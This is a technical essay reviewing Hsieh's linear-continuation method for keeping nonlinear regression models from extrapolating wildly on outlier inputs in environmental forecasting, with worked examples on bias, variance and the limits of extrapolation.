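Hsieh's study of six environmental datasets, posted in March 2020, is the main test of linear continuation, which it compares with a global linear fit. In environmental science, nonlinear regression models often do only slightly better than linear regression, and occasionally worse, even though they can represent far more relationships. Hsieh proposes that this happens because nonlinear models are better on ordinary inputs but lose much of that advantage on a small number of inputs outside the training data.

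A small share of unfamiliar inputs can be enough to give a nonlinear model a higher average error than a linear one. Suppose a nonlinear model has an average error of 10 on ordinary inputs and 300 on the unfamiliar 1%, while a linear regression has average errors of 12 and 60. The overall average is then 12.9 for the nonlinear model and 12.5 for the linear one, even though the linear model is worse on the ordinary 99% of inputs.

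A nonlinear model may also have little advantage over a linear one when no input is unusual. Hsieh, in *Introduction to Environmental Data Science*, shows that averaging daily data over a month can hide a nonlinear relation. The example is $y=x+x^2$ plus noise, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the daily data, the squared term contributes twice as much variance as the linear term. After averaging over 30 independent days, the nonlinear part that a model could still recover from the average of $x$ has only one-fifteenth of the variance of the linear part, so a nonlinear model has little to gain. Hsieh (2022), in *Evolution of machine learning in environmental science*, adds that nonlinear models need relatively large samples to excel, which fields such as oceanography and climate science often lack.

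Splitting the test data into familiar and unfamiliar inputs helps distinguish these explanations. If averaging or a small sample were the whole problem, the nonlinear model should have little advantage on familiar inputs either.

### Hsieh's method, step by step

The method changes an already trained model's predictions only for outliers, which here means inputs far from the training inputs.

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every training input from the training mean, and take the 99th percentile as the cutoff.
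2. Treat a new input as a candidate outlier if its distance exceeds the cutoff, then apply a further condition that involves its nearest neighbour in the training data.
3. For an input that passes the test, estimate the nonlinear model's slope inside the data in four ways, and extend each slope in a straight line to the new input.
4. Take the median of the four resulting predictions and the nonlinear model's own prediction.

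Distance to the nearest neighbour adds information that distance from the mean lacks. Two inputs can be equally far from the mean while only one has training points nearby, and the model has much better support for that one.

A slope estimate needs the model's predictions at two points. If $\mathbf x_b$ lies near the edge of the data and $\mathbf x_a$ lies further in, on the same line as the new input $\mathbf x$, the linear continuation is

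$$\hat y_{\text{lin}}(\mathbf x)=f(\mathbf x_b)+\frac{f(\mathbf x_b)-f(\mathbf x_a)}{\lVert\mathbf x_b-\mathbf x_a\rVert}\,\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf x_b\rVert .$$

Two of Hsieh's slopes come from the nearest neighbour, with step sizes of 0.25 and 0.5. The other two come from the direction of the centre of the data, with step sizes of 0.5 and 1.

The step size matters because the formula magnifies small errors. Suppose the new input is 3 units beyond $\mathbf x_b$ and the model's prediction at $\mathbf x_a$ is off by 1. This shifts the extrapolated value by 12 with a step of 0.25, but only by 3 with a step of 1. A longer step is therefore more stable, but it measures the slope over a wider stretch of the curve, which may differ from the slope at the edge. The choice of direction also involves a trade-off. Stepping towards the nearest neighbour reflects local conditions, but that neighbour may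 be atypical, while stepping towards the centre leads to inputs that the training data cover better.

The median in the last step is always the nonlinear model's own prediction, limited to the range between the middle two of the four linear predictions. If the linear predictions are 40, 55, 60 and 90, a nonlinear prediction of 58 stays 58, one of 900 becomes 60 and one of −200 becomes 55. The nonlinear model can therefore still influence the result, but only within that range.

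This protects against a wild nonlinear prediction and one bad slope. It gives less protection if several slopes share an error, and they easily can because they all come from the same fitted model. For example, if a few noisy points make the model bend upward near the edge of the training data, all four lines may be too steep.

### The experiment

Hsieh divided the six datasets into training and test data in eleven ways. The nonlinear models were extreme learning machines, which are networks with one hidden layer. In the formula for a one-layer network, the parameters inside the hidden units, $\mathbf w_i$ and $b_i$, are random and stay fixed. Training fits only the $\beta_i$, the weights that combine the units' outputs, by linear regression.

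Because this kind of training is fast, Hsieh could run a large experiment, with three activation functions (sigmoid, radial basis and softplus), ensembles of 100 networks and 200 trials. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members largely cancels differences due to the random weights, but not errors common to all the members. If every softplus network continues a rising trend that in reality stops, their average will continue it too.

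The comparison used two scores, calculated separately for outliers and other test inputs. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. The Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order of the cases matches their true order, and it is 1 if the two orders are the same.

An absurd prediction can affect the mean absolute error much more than the rank correlation. If 100 predictions are each off by 10, adding one that is off by 1,000 roughly doubles the mean absolute error, from 10 to 19.8. The rank correlation depends only on order. If the other predictions are in perfect order and the lowest of 101 outcomes gets the highest prediction, the rank correlation falls only from 1 to 0.94. A method that mainly removes absurd values should therefore improve the absolute error much more than the rank correlation.

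### What the tests found

The nonlinear models beat linear regression on ordinary inputs but often lost to it on outliers. This supports Hsieh's explanation of the puzzle, because the nonlinear models had found real structure that linear regression missed, and they tended to do worse where they had to extrapolate.

Linear continuation removed the worst of the nonlinear models' errors on outliers, but it was only slightly better than the global linear fit in mean absolute error and no better in rank correlation. According to the study's abstract, the method tends to outperform both alternatives on outliers. This is fair for absolute error, but the two scores together show a weaker advantage over linear regression than the abstract suggests.

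The size of this lead also matters to a forecaster, because a global linear fit takes one line of code and involves no nearest neighbours or step sizes. If it does almost as well on outliers, most of the practical benefit comes from avoiding the raw nonlinear prediction, and which straight line replaces it matters less. Linear continuation still gives a smoother transition, but a forecaster who already runs a linear regression as a benchmark would lose little by using it as the fallback.

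Hsieh recommends screening new inputs for outliers before relying on a nonlinear prediction. For an outlier, the forecaster can then use linear continuation or ordinary linear regression, or warn that no reliable prediction is available.

### Rain in Beijing

Hsieh trained the models on data from 2013 to 2015 to predict the hourly concentration of PM2.5, fine particles up to 2.5 micrometres in diameter, and tested them on data from 2010 to 2012. Cumulative rainfall is an important input because rain washes particles out of the air. The most striking outlier is the Beijing storm, with 223 mm of rain compared with a training maximum of 51.1 mm.

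The storm's rainfall is 172 mm beyond the edge of the training data, a distance more than three times the whole range of rainfall in that data. An error of 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre per millimetre in the estimated effect of rain therefore becomes an error of 17 micrograms per cubic metre in the prediction. The nonlinear models had no data to determine the effect of rain even that precisely, and Hsieh's textbook calls the result wild extrapolation.

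A straight line can also make physically impossible predictions. A distribution that Hsieh fitted to the Beijing data from 2010 to 2015 has a mean concentration of about 96 micrograms per cubic metre. If a line starts at this mean when there is no rain and falls by 0.5 for each millimetre, it predicts a plausible concentration of about 70 at 51.1 mm, but −16 at 223 mm. The real effect of rain has to weaken at some point because the concentration can't fall below zero. Even so, a line may be much closer to the truth than a wild nonlinear prediction.

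Linear continuation could do better if the nonlinear model had already learned that the effect of rain weakens, because its slope at the edge would then be shallower than the global slope. It would do worse if the air in the few rainiest training hours was unusually clean or dirty for reasons other than rain. Cumulative rainfall is a running total, so those hours may well come from a single storm and share the same wind and traffic.

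### Snow on the Stave River

The second large outlier came from predicting streamflow in the Stave River in British Columbia. The snow variable reached 231 mm in the test data, 3.6 times its training maximum of 64 mm.

The two straight lines can disagree even when both are estimated well. Snow, for example, adds water to a river when it melts, so its effect depends on temperature. Suppose each millimetre of snow adds 0.4 cubic metres per second to the flow on warm days and nothing on cold days, and half of the days are warm. A linear regression without a term for this interaction would give snow a slope of about 0.2 on every day, so going from 64 to 231 mm would add 33 cubic metres per second to its prediction. A linear continuation from a nonlinear model that has learned the interaction would add 67 on a warm day and nothing on a cold one.

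Those differences are large for this river, whose average flow between 1985 and 2011 was about 34 cubic metres per second. Unlike a global linear fit, the continuation can carry information about current conditions into the unfamiliar region. This helps only if the interaction holds at snow depths several times greater than any in the training data. Hsieh's overall results suggest that the benefit was modest on average, since the continuation performed only slightly better than linear regression.

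### Mild and severe outliers

Beijing and the Stave River are extreme cases. An input just past the 99th percentile gets the same outlier label as the Beijing storm, though it may need hardly any extrapolation. Hsieh therefore also measures the severity of the outliers in each split, using a quantity called $r_{\text{outl}}$. Severity affects how the linear and nonlinear models compare. At Jersey, where the outliers were mild, the nonlinear model did well on them.

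That result makes sense because, just outside the training range, a smooth nonlinear model has had little distance over which to diverge from the true function, and the structure it learned may still apply. A linear model can already be wrong there, as in the quadratic example, where it was off by 1.5 at the edge. The nonlinear model does worse only once its extrapolation error exceeds the linear model's error from assuming a linear relationship.

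Jersey is therefore evidence against replacing the nonlinear model for every input beyond a fixed percentile. The median step reduces the harm from an unnecessary replacement because it keeps the nonlinear prediction when it lies between the middle two linear ones. A direct switch to a global linear fit discards the nonlinear prediction even when the input is barely unusual and the prediction is good.

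### How far the evidence goes

The experiment used three activation functions, which level off, fade or become linear far from the data, but all the networks had a single hidden layer with random weights. A network that learns its hidden weights may have a different slope at the edge of the training data, and its ensemble members may vary in different ways.

ReLU networks already extrapolate in straight lines, so linear continuation would change very little. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) treats such a line as a failure when the true function is $y=x^2$. Hsieh's remedy couldn't fix this, because the new line would have roughly the same slope.

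The method would hardly work for tree-based models. Hsieh notes in a 2022 article that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, often beats deep networks on tabular data, the kind used in Hsieh's experiment. A tree's output is a series of flat steps. Two points 0.25 apart usually fall on the same step, which gives a slope of zero. If they fall on different steps, a jump of 12 in the prediction gives a slope of 48, and neither slope reflects the trend. A global linear fit could still serve as a fallback, but Hsieh's results don't show whether it would beat the constant prediction a forest makes beyond its training data.

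Some of the test sets also contained few outliers, partly because of how outliers were defined. If the test data came from the same distribution as a large training set, about 1% of the test inputs would exceed the cutoff, or about ten in a test set of 1,000, before the nearest-neighbour condition removed any. A rank correlation from so few cases is very imprecise. With 20 independent cases and no real relation, its standard deviation is about 0.23. Finding no lead in rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two straight lines rank outliers equally well.

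Environmental outliers are often not independent. A storm that lasts 20 hours can supply 20 outliers that all test the model on the same heavy rain. Repeating the fit 200 times shows how much the results depend on chance in the fitting, but it doesn't add any storms. The eleven splits are similarly limited because they come from only six datasets.

The 99th percentile is an arbitrary cutoff. It does adjust to the number of variables, since for normally distributed data it corresponds to a distance of 3.0 with two variables and 4.8 with ten. But it depends only on the inputs, so it would be the same however well the model extrapolates. Moving it to the 95th percentile would label about five times as many inputs from the training distribution as outliers, most of them mild, and the results at Jersey suggest that this would make the nonlinear model look better on outliers. The average advantage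 of a linear fallback therefore depends partly on the cutoff. Hsieh's caveat about non-normal data also applies here, since rainfall has many zeros and occasional extremes.

Hsieh also recommends leaving outliers out when comparing models. This makes sense for finding out which model has better learned the relation within the range of the data, because one storm can otherwise decide the ranking. It is bad advice for choosing a model to issue forecasts. Floods and record storms are often what matters most to forecast users, and a comparison without them would favour a model that is slightly better on ordinary days but useless in an emergency. Scoring ordinary inputs and outliers separately would avoid both problems. Hsieh's own results are informative because they cover the two groups separately.

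### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Hsieh (2018) presented the method before the full study, in a conference talk titled *Improving Forecasts of Extreme Values by Machine Learning Models Using Occam's Razor*. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The talk's abstract reports better forecasts of streamflow, precipitation and suspended sediment, but doesn't give the size of the improvement or compare the method with ordinary linear regression. The later study made that comparison, and linear continuation looks less impressive in it than in the study's other comparisons.

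In the 2022 article, Hsieh writes that nonlinear extrapolation is "an ill-posed problem", meaning that the data don't determine a unique, stable answer, and that this applies to any nonlinear statistical model as well as to machine learning. The textbook (Hsieh, 2023) adds that the problem is worse for environmental data than for images, because wind speed, rainfall and pollution have no guaranteed upper limit. It also reprints the study's toy example, with the linear continuation marked beside the nonlinear curves. Its chapter *Forecast Verification and Post-processing* discusses extrapolation along with methods for checking and correcting a finished model's output.

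*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) shares much of this design but uses a different fallback. It also leaves the trained model unchanged and uses the Mahalanobis distance by default, but it moves gradually from the model's prediction to the fallback. The paper separates the question of when to distrust a model from the question of what to predict instead, which makes Hsieh's results easier to interpret. The poor performance of nonlinear models on outliers is evidence for distrusting them there, but does not by itself justify replacing them with a linear model.

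For regression, TrustMix's default fallback is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's own predictions on the training data, so the fallback prediction and its uncertainty are the same for every input. Ziomek and colleagues consider it dangerous to continue a linear trend, because a ReLU network that does so eventually makes extreme predictions where caution would be better, while Hsieh treats a linear trend as the cautious choice. The disagreement is partly about distance, because the error from a slightly wrong slope is small near the data but grows without limit farther away.

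In the Beijing example, a constant fallback near the average of 96 micrograms per cubic metre can never predict a negative concentration, but it does not account for heavy rain cleaning the air. A linear fallback does, but it can extrapolate the effect of rain so far that it predicts a negative concentration.

The TrustMix experiments include a weather dataset with unfamiliar inputs from other stations and periods. Ziomek and colleagues scored the predicted distributions by their negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a method assigns a higher probability to what happened. On the unfamiliar data, the median score was 1.64 for the original network and 0.24 for TrustMix. A competing method with no fallback, which only adjusted the network's estimates of its own uncertainty, scored 0.26, so most of the improvement on this dataset didn't require switching to a simpler prediction. The comparison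 doesn't include a linear fallback, although TrustMix would accept one, because the user can specify any distribution that depends on the input as the fallback. The evidence for linear continuation still comes mainly from Hsieh's six datasets.

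## When a straight line predicts well

If a modeller could draw many training sets from the same source and fit the same kind of model to each, the predictions for a given input would scatter around some average. Bias is the difference between that average and the true value, and variance measures the scatter. Together they give the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

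Outside the range of the training data, bias arises when a model has the wrong shape, and variance arises when the data determine its slope or curve poorly. A straight line often has more bias than a flexible model but less variance. It predicts better when it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias, and in simple cases we can calculate both changes.

### How curvature limits the bias

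Suppose the base model has learned the true value and slope at the edge of the data, $x=a$. The error of a linear continuation then depends only on how much the true slope changes beyond the edge. Curvature, the second derivative $f''$, is the rate of that change. If its size never exceeds $M$, the true slope at a distance $t$ past the edge differs from the line's slope by at most $Mt$. Adding up these differences out to a distance $h$ gives

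$$\big|f(a+h)-f(a)-f'(a)h\big|\le\int_0^h Mt\,dt=\frac{Mh^2}{2}.$$

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the bound. In *Linear Approximation*, Magyar approximates $\sqrt x$ near 1 with the line $1+\tfrac12(x-1)$, which gives 1.05 at $x=1.1$, with an error below 0.002. At $x=4$, the same line gives 2.5, while the true value is 2.

A real base model also has errors at the edge. If its value there is off by $e_0$ and its slope by $e_1$, the bound becomes $e_0+e_1h+Mh^2/2$. The modeller has to assume $M$, because it describes the true function in the unseen region.

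The bound also helps in choosing between a line and a constant. A constant continuation ignores the slope, which adds $f'(a)h$ to its error. The line is certain to be closer when $h<|f'(a)|/M$. This range is long where the function is steep and bends slowly, and short where it is nearly flat.

A global linear fit has no such guarantee, because it can already be wrong at the edge of the data, and more data won't fix this. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) simulated data from a function made of straight pieces with different slopes, then used several regression methods to estimate how high or low the function could go outside the data. The estimated limits converged with a neural network as the sample grew, but not with linear regression, because a single line can't match a bent function even inside the data.

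Hsieh found that linear continuation did well on the Stave River when the snow became exceptionally deep in February and March 2011. The nonlinear model predicted far too much streamflow, and the linear regression predicted too little because it had learned that deep snow goes with low flow, since frozen water stays out of the river.

### A worked example

Hsieh's toy function, $f(x)=x+0.2x^2$, has a curvature of 0.4 everywhere. This example puts the edges of the data at −2 and 2, about where they were in Hsieh's sample. At $x=2$, the function has a value of 2.8 and a slope of 1.8. With standard normal inputs and unlimited data, the global linear fit is $0.2+x$.

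| | At $x=4$ | At $x=-4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| Linear continuation | 6.4 | −1.6 |
| Global linear fit | 4.2 | −3.8 |
| Constant continuation | 2.8 | −1.2 |

Linear continuation is off by 0.8 on both sides, which equals the bound, $0.4\times2^2/2$, because the curvature is at its maximum throughout.

On the left, the slope at $x=-2$ is only 0.2, and the function reaches its minimum at −2.5 and turns upward, while the line keeps falling. The rule above guarantees that the line is closer than the constant only up to a distance of $0.2/0.4=0.5$, and beyond that the constant is closer. On the right, the line is closer at every distance because the true slope keeps increasing.

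These figures apply when the function is known exactly within the range of the data. Hsieh's networks had to learn it from points whose noise had twice the standard deviation of the signal. Linear continuation still came closer to the truth than the networks' own extrapolations for all three activation functions.

### How variance grows with distance

For a line fitted to $n$ points with noise variance $\sigma^2$, LSHTM's *Additional material*, from a statistics course at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, gives the variance of the prediction as

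$$\operatorname{Var}\hat y(x)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}\right),\qquad S_{xx}=\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

The $1/n$ term reflects uncertainty about the line's height at the mean $\bar x$. The other term reflects uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with the square of the distance from the mean. For standard normal inputs, $S_{xx}$ is about $n$, so the variance is roughly $\sigma^2(1+x^2)/n$.

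A quadratic has one more coefficient to estimate. Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2019), in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth*, give the general formula for polynomials, which is $\sigma^2/n$ times a sum of squares, $\sum_k q_k(x)^2$. The $q_k$ are polynomials of increasing degree, scaled so that over the training inputs each has an average square of 1 and any two have an average product of 0. For standard normal inputs they are $1$, $x$ and $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, so the quadratic's variance is

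$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+x^2+\frac{(x^2-1)^2}{2}\right).$$

At $x=4$ the factor multiplying $\sigma^2/n$ is 17 for the line and 129.5 for the quadratic.

Better placement of the observations reduces both variances but leaves a large gap between them. Suppose an experimenter can choose inputs between −1 and 1 and wants a prediction at $x=2$. With evenly spread inputs, the factors are 13 for a line and about 164 for a quadratic. The best possible placements reduce these to 4 and 49, according to a result that Bos and colleagues cite. The best placement for the line puts three quarters of the observations at 1 and the rest at −1, which leaves no way to detect a curve.

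A fitted line can also depend heavily on very few points. In *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007) split 694 American colleges into groups and predicted professors' salaries in each. A single college largely determined the slope of the line in one group, and two colleges made a cubic curve turn upward in another. The data for these colleges are correct, so deleting them is not a solution.

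The confidence interval that software prints around a regression line accounts only for variance. LSHTM's course warns that extrapolation also rests on the untestable assumption that the relation stays linear. An interval far outside the data can therefore be narrow and still exclude the true value.

### When a line beats the correct curve

Now compare the global line with a quadratic on Hsieh's toy function. The quadratic has the correct form, so it has no bias. The line's bias is $0.2+x-(x+0.2x^2)=-0.2(x^2-1)$. The signal has a variance of 1.08, so noise with twice its standard deviation has a variance of 4.32. The line has the smaller expected error when its squared bias is less than the quadratic's extra variance:

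$$0.04\,(x^2-1)^2<\frac{4.32}{n}\cdot\frac{(x^2-1)^2}{2}$$

The factor $(x^2-1)^2$ cancels, leaving $n<54$. With fewer than about 54 training points, the wrong model beats the right one at every input except $x=\pm1$, where they tie. With more, the quadratic wins everywhere else, however far out the input lies. (The exact threshold varies a little from sample to sample, because the inputs never match the normal distribution perfectly.)

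The same threshold follows from a result about prediction inside the data. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, reports that leaving $q$ variables out of a correct linear regression improves its predictions if

$$q\sigma^2>\boldsymbol\beta_2^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X_2^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf I-\mathbf H_1)\mathbf X_2\boldsymbol\beta_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the sum, over the training points, of the squares of the part of the omitted variables' effect that the remaining variables can't reproduce. In the toy example the omitted variable is $x^2$, and the inequality becomes $4.32>0.08n$, which again gives a threshold of $n=54$. In effect, a term is worth keeping if its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of its estimate, wherever the next input falls.

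Linear continuation is a compromise between the two models. The table gives the expected squared error of all three, with the continuation starting from the fitted quadratic at $x=2$.

| Training points | Input | Global line | Linear continuation | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 25 | 4 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 8 | 170 | 126 | 354 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
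| 100 | 4 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 8 | 162 | 70 | 89 |

With 100 points, linear continuation predicts better than even the correctly specified quadratic out to about $x=12$, because it relies less on a noisy estimate of the curvature. Its relative advantage is greatest at about $x=5$, where its expected squared error is about a third smaller than the quadratic's. Beyond about $x=12$, the line's bias outweighs this advantage, so the result supports Hsieh's method only at shorter distances. If the complex model has the right form, a large distance is therefore not in itself a reason to switch to a simpler one.

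### When distance does matter

The result changes if the complex model has flexibility that the true function doesn't need. A cubic fitted to the same 100 points is also unbiased, since the estimate of its extra coefficient is zero on average. But that estimate is noisy, and its effect on the variance grows like $x^6$, while the squared bias of the global line grows only like $x^4$. At $x=2$ the expected squared error is 0.44 for the cubic and 0.58 for the line. At $x=4$ it is 25.1 for the cubic and 9.7 for the line. In this example, a forecaster would do better using the cubic near the data and the line farther out.

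Neural networks have far more surplus flexibility than a cubic. In one of Hsieh's ensembles, most of the 100 members predicted large negative pollution concentrations during the Beijing storm, while many others predicted large positive ones, so the training data did not determine even the sign of the prediction. Falling back to a simpler model helps most when the complex model's behaviour outside the data is arbitrary in this way. It helps much less when the complex model's equation comes from a well-tested theory.

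### Conditions that favour a line

- The input is only a short distance past the edge. Halving the distance cuts the curvature bound to a quarter.
- The function bends little relative to its slope. A steep, gently curving relation also gives the line a long lead over a constant.
- The data are noisy or scarce, so extra coefficients cost more in variance than they save in bias. Shmueli adds strongly correlated inputs, whose separate effects are hard to estimate. A correlation of 0.9 between two inputs makes the variance of each coefficient about five times as large as with no correlation.
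- The variables are averages, such as monthly means, which can hide a nonlinear relation in the daily data.
- A transformation has made the relation nearly linear.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, quantify the effect of noise on polynomials fitted to evenly spaced samples of a very smooth function. Raising the degree reduces the approximation error but amplifies the noise exponentially. If there are enough samples, the best degree is approximately $\log(Q/\varepsilon)/\log\rho$, rounded down, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the samples, $Q$ bounds the size of the function, and $\rho$ measures its smoothness. With $\rho=2$, the best degree is 9 when the sample error is 0.1% of $Q$, 3 when it is 10%, and 1 (a straight line) when it is 30%.

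When the data are noisy, a global line can predict better than linear continuation, which depends on the slope at the edge of the data. That slope is harder to estimate than the overall trend. In the table above, the global line does better at $x=3$ and $x=4$ with 25 points.

The easiest way for a modeller to create the conditions for a straight line is to transform the outcome. *Accuracy Prediction for NAS Acceleration using Feature Selection and Extrapolation* (2022), which predicts how well candidate neural networks will perform, assumes that the outcome is a known curve $f$ applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. The method applies the inverse curve $f^{-1}$ to the outcomes and then fits an ordinary linear regression. For example, suppose a proportion follows the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the data stop at $x=1$. A straight line that continues from there at the curve's slope predicts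 1.32 at $x=4$, which is impossible for a proportion. The transformed outcome $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$ is exactly $x$, so a line fitted to it and converted back gives the correct value, 0.98.

The wrong transformation can make extrapolation worse. Hsieh took the logarithm of the Stave River's flow, which guarantees a positive prediction but turns a straight line into exponential growth or decay. The deepest snow was 167 mm beyond the training maximum, so an error of 0.01 per millimetre in the log-scale slope would multiply the predicted flow there by 5.3.

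### Where straight lines fail

Outcomes that level off are a common problem for straight lines. In the sigmoid example, a constant continuation gives 0.73 at $x=4$, closer to the truth than the line's 1.32. Predictions can also fall outside an outcome's possible range. During the Beijing storm, most predictions from the linear regression, linear continuation and the nonlinear models were negative before Hsieh set them to zero. Zero was reasonable there because the observed pollution had dropped to a low level.

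If an outcome is periodic, a straight line can predict it accurately for a while and then become absurd. Suppose the average temperature follows a smooth yearly cycle from 0 °C in mid-January to 20 °C in mid-July, and the records run from January to mid-April. At the end of the records, the temperature is 10 °C and rising by 5.2 °C a month. A line that continues at this rate predicts 41 °C for mid-October, when the true temperature is 10 °C again.

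The data may show no sign of a threshold that lies beyond them. If water flows over a dam's spillway only above a level of 10 metres, and the records stop at 9 metres, every recorded flow is zero. A straight line fitted to those records predicts zero flow at 12 metres, and so does any other polynomial. The curvature bound does not apply, because the slope changes abruptly at the threshold and no finite $M$ bounds the curvature there.

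Some abrupt changes do leave traces in the data. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of a phase transition, such as the point where a cooling mixture separates into two phases, and tested them on the other. Low-order polynomials and kernel methods did better than a standard neural network on four of five physical systems. For the mixture, the polynomial's mean squared error was 0.14% of the variance of the true values, compared with 32% for the network.

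Wei and colleagues say the networks fail because they extrapolate in nearly straight or flat lines, which can't follow a change of phase. This explanation may be incomplete. In a simple textbook model, a system settles at the value of $m$ that minimises the energy $(T-1)m^2+m^4$, where $T$ is the temperature. Above $T=1$ the minimum is at $m=0$, and at $T=0.5$ there are two minima, at $m=\pm0.5$. For any fixed $m$ the energy is a straight line in $T$, so linear extrapolation with the right slopes would predict both minima, and a network that fails on such a system must have the wrong slopes.

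For the fifth system, a layer of fluid heated from below, Wei and colleagues extrapolated from strong heating, where the fluid circulates, to weak heating, where it is still. The temperature profile of still fluid doesn't depend on the strength of the heating, so the network's flat extrapolation was nearly right. Its error was 1.8% of the variance, compared with 3.2% for the polynomial. But the network misplaced the onset of circulation by 10.8%, compared with 5.0% for the polynomial.

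## Why no rule of extrapolation is guaranteed

A straight line predicted well in some of these examples and badly in others, depending on how the true function continued past the data. No rule that uses only the training data can guarantee accurate extrapolation, because a finite dataset is compatible with any value at a new input.

### Functions that agree on the data

Take training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a function $f$ that fits their outcomes, and a new input $x^*$. For any number $c$, define

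$$g(x)=f(x)+c\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x-x_i}{x^*-x_i}.$$

At each training input, one factor of the product is zero, so $g$ fits the data exactly as well as $f$. At $x^*$, every factor is 1, so $g$ is higher than $f$ by $c$. For any fallback, whether a constant, a line or the base model itself, some choice of $c$ makes its prediction at $x^*$ wrong by a million.

This $g$ may swing widely between the training points, so more data could expose it. A second construction doesn't have that weakness. Let $g$ equal $f$ up to the edge of the data, $b$, and beyond it let

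$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,e^{-1/(x-b)}.$$

The extra term's derivatives are all zero at $b$, so $g$ has derivatives of every order there if $f$ does. One unit past $b$, the two functions differ by $c/e$, where $c$ can be any number. We couldn't distinguish them even with unlimited, noise-free data up to $b$.

### A sine and a polynomial

Those functions are artificial, but familiar formulas can cause much the same trouble. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare $\sin x$ with its ninth-order Taylor polynomial,

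$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!},$$

which matches the sine's value and first nine derivatives at zero. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the root-mean-square difference between them is only 0.0016. Past $\pi$ they separate quickly. At $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9, and at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 again and the polynomial is 796.

Suppose a modeller knows that one of these two functions produced the data and only has to decide which. With $n$ observations from the window and normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a chance of choosing correctly above

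$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.1$ and 100 observations the limit is 53%, barely better than a coin toss. A 95% guarantee would take at least 42,000 observations or so. The limit covers every method that uses only data from the window, including cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

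The limit does not apply when there is no noise or the sample is huge, because even a tiny difference then shows up, so the sine example is weaker than the constructed functions above. But a model may fail to use a difference that is detectable in principle. The same researchers trained one kind of network on noise-free data from each function and tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. It continued both functions in nearly the same way, and wrongly in both cases. Measured against the sine, its average error was 156% of the average true value when trained on the sine and 154% when trained on the polynomial. Measured against the polynomial, its average error was about 100% in both cases.

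TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, stayed within 10% of the sine in both cases. Its forecast was good when the sine was the truth and useless when the polynomial was. The forecast evidently came mostly from the model's earlier training, since the input data made so little difference.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

People often cite David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem as the reason no learning method is best everywhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possible answers. Any prediction gets both bowls right under one of these answers, one bowl right under two, and neither right under the last. Averaged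 over the four answers, every method has an error rate of 50%.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His average gives equal weight to every possible answer, which amounts to assuming that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Under that assumption, nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified it. They defend the weaker claim that any algorithm that maps data to predictions does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This rules out a fallback that always succeeds, but it doesn't make all fallbacks equally good for streamflow or air pollution.

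The theorem also applies less well to regression, because it assumes that error is measured by counting wrong answers and need not hold for other measures. For example, if each unseen outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the training data, learning is impossible, but always predicting 0.5 still has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for predicting 0 or 1.

Aguilar and colleagues point to a further difference. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any unseen input, including one between two training points, but there an assumption of smoothness is enough to get around it, because neighbouring points then constrain the answer. Smoothness doesn't help to choose between the sine and the polynomial, since both are as smooth as a function can be, but observations from just past $\pi$ would.

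### The Occam's razor argument

Hsieh nevertheless gives a general reason for preferring a line, which has three premises:

1. Outside the training data, no data support the complex model.
2. Without such support, a forecaster should prefer the simpler model.
3. The linear model is the simpler one.

The first premise is too strong. If a function's slope doesn't jump, then the slope at the edge of the data is evidence about the slope just past it. Linear continuation depends on this, because it takes its slope from the nonlinear model. Someone who accepted the premise strictly would have to give up that method, and would have no better grounds for a global linear fit, which has no data out there either. Hsieh's results fit the milder view that support weakens with distance from the data. Linear continuation had a slightly lower absolute error than the global fit, as one would expect if the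 nonlinear model's behaviour near the edge provides some information about what lies beyond it. In the Beijing storm, which was far past the edge, that behaviour seems to have provided hardly any.

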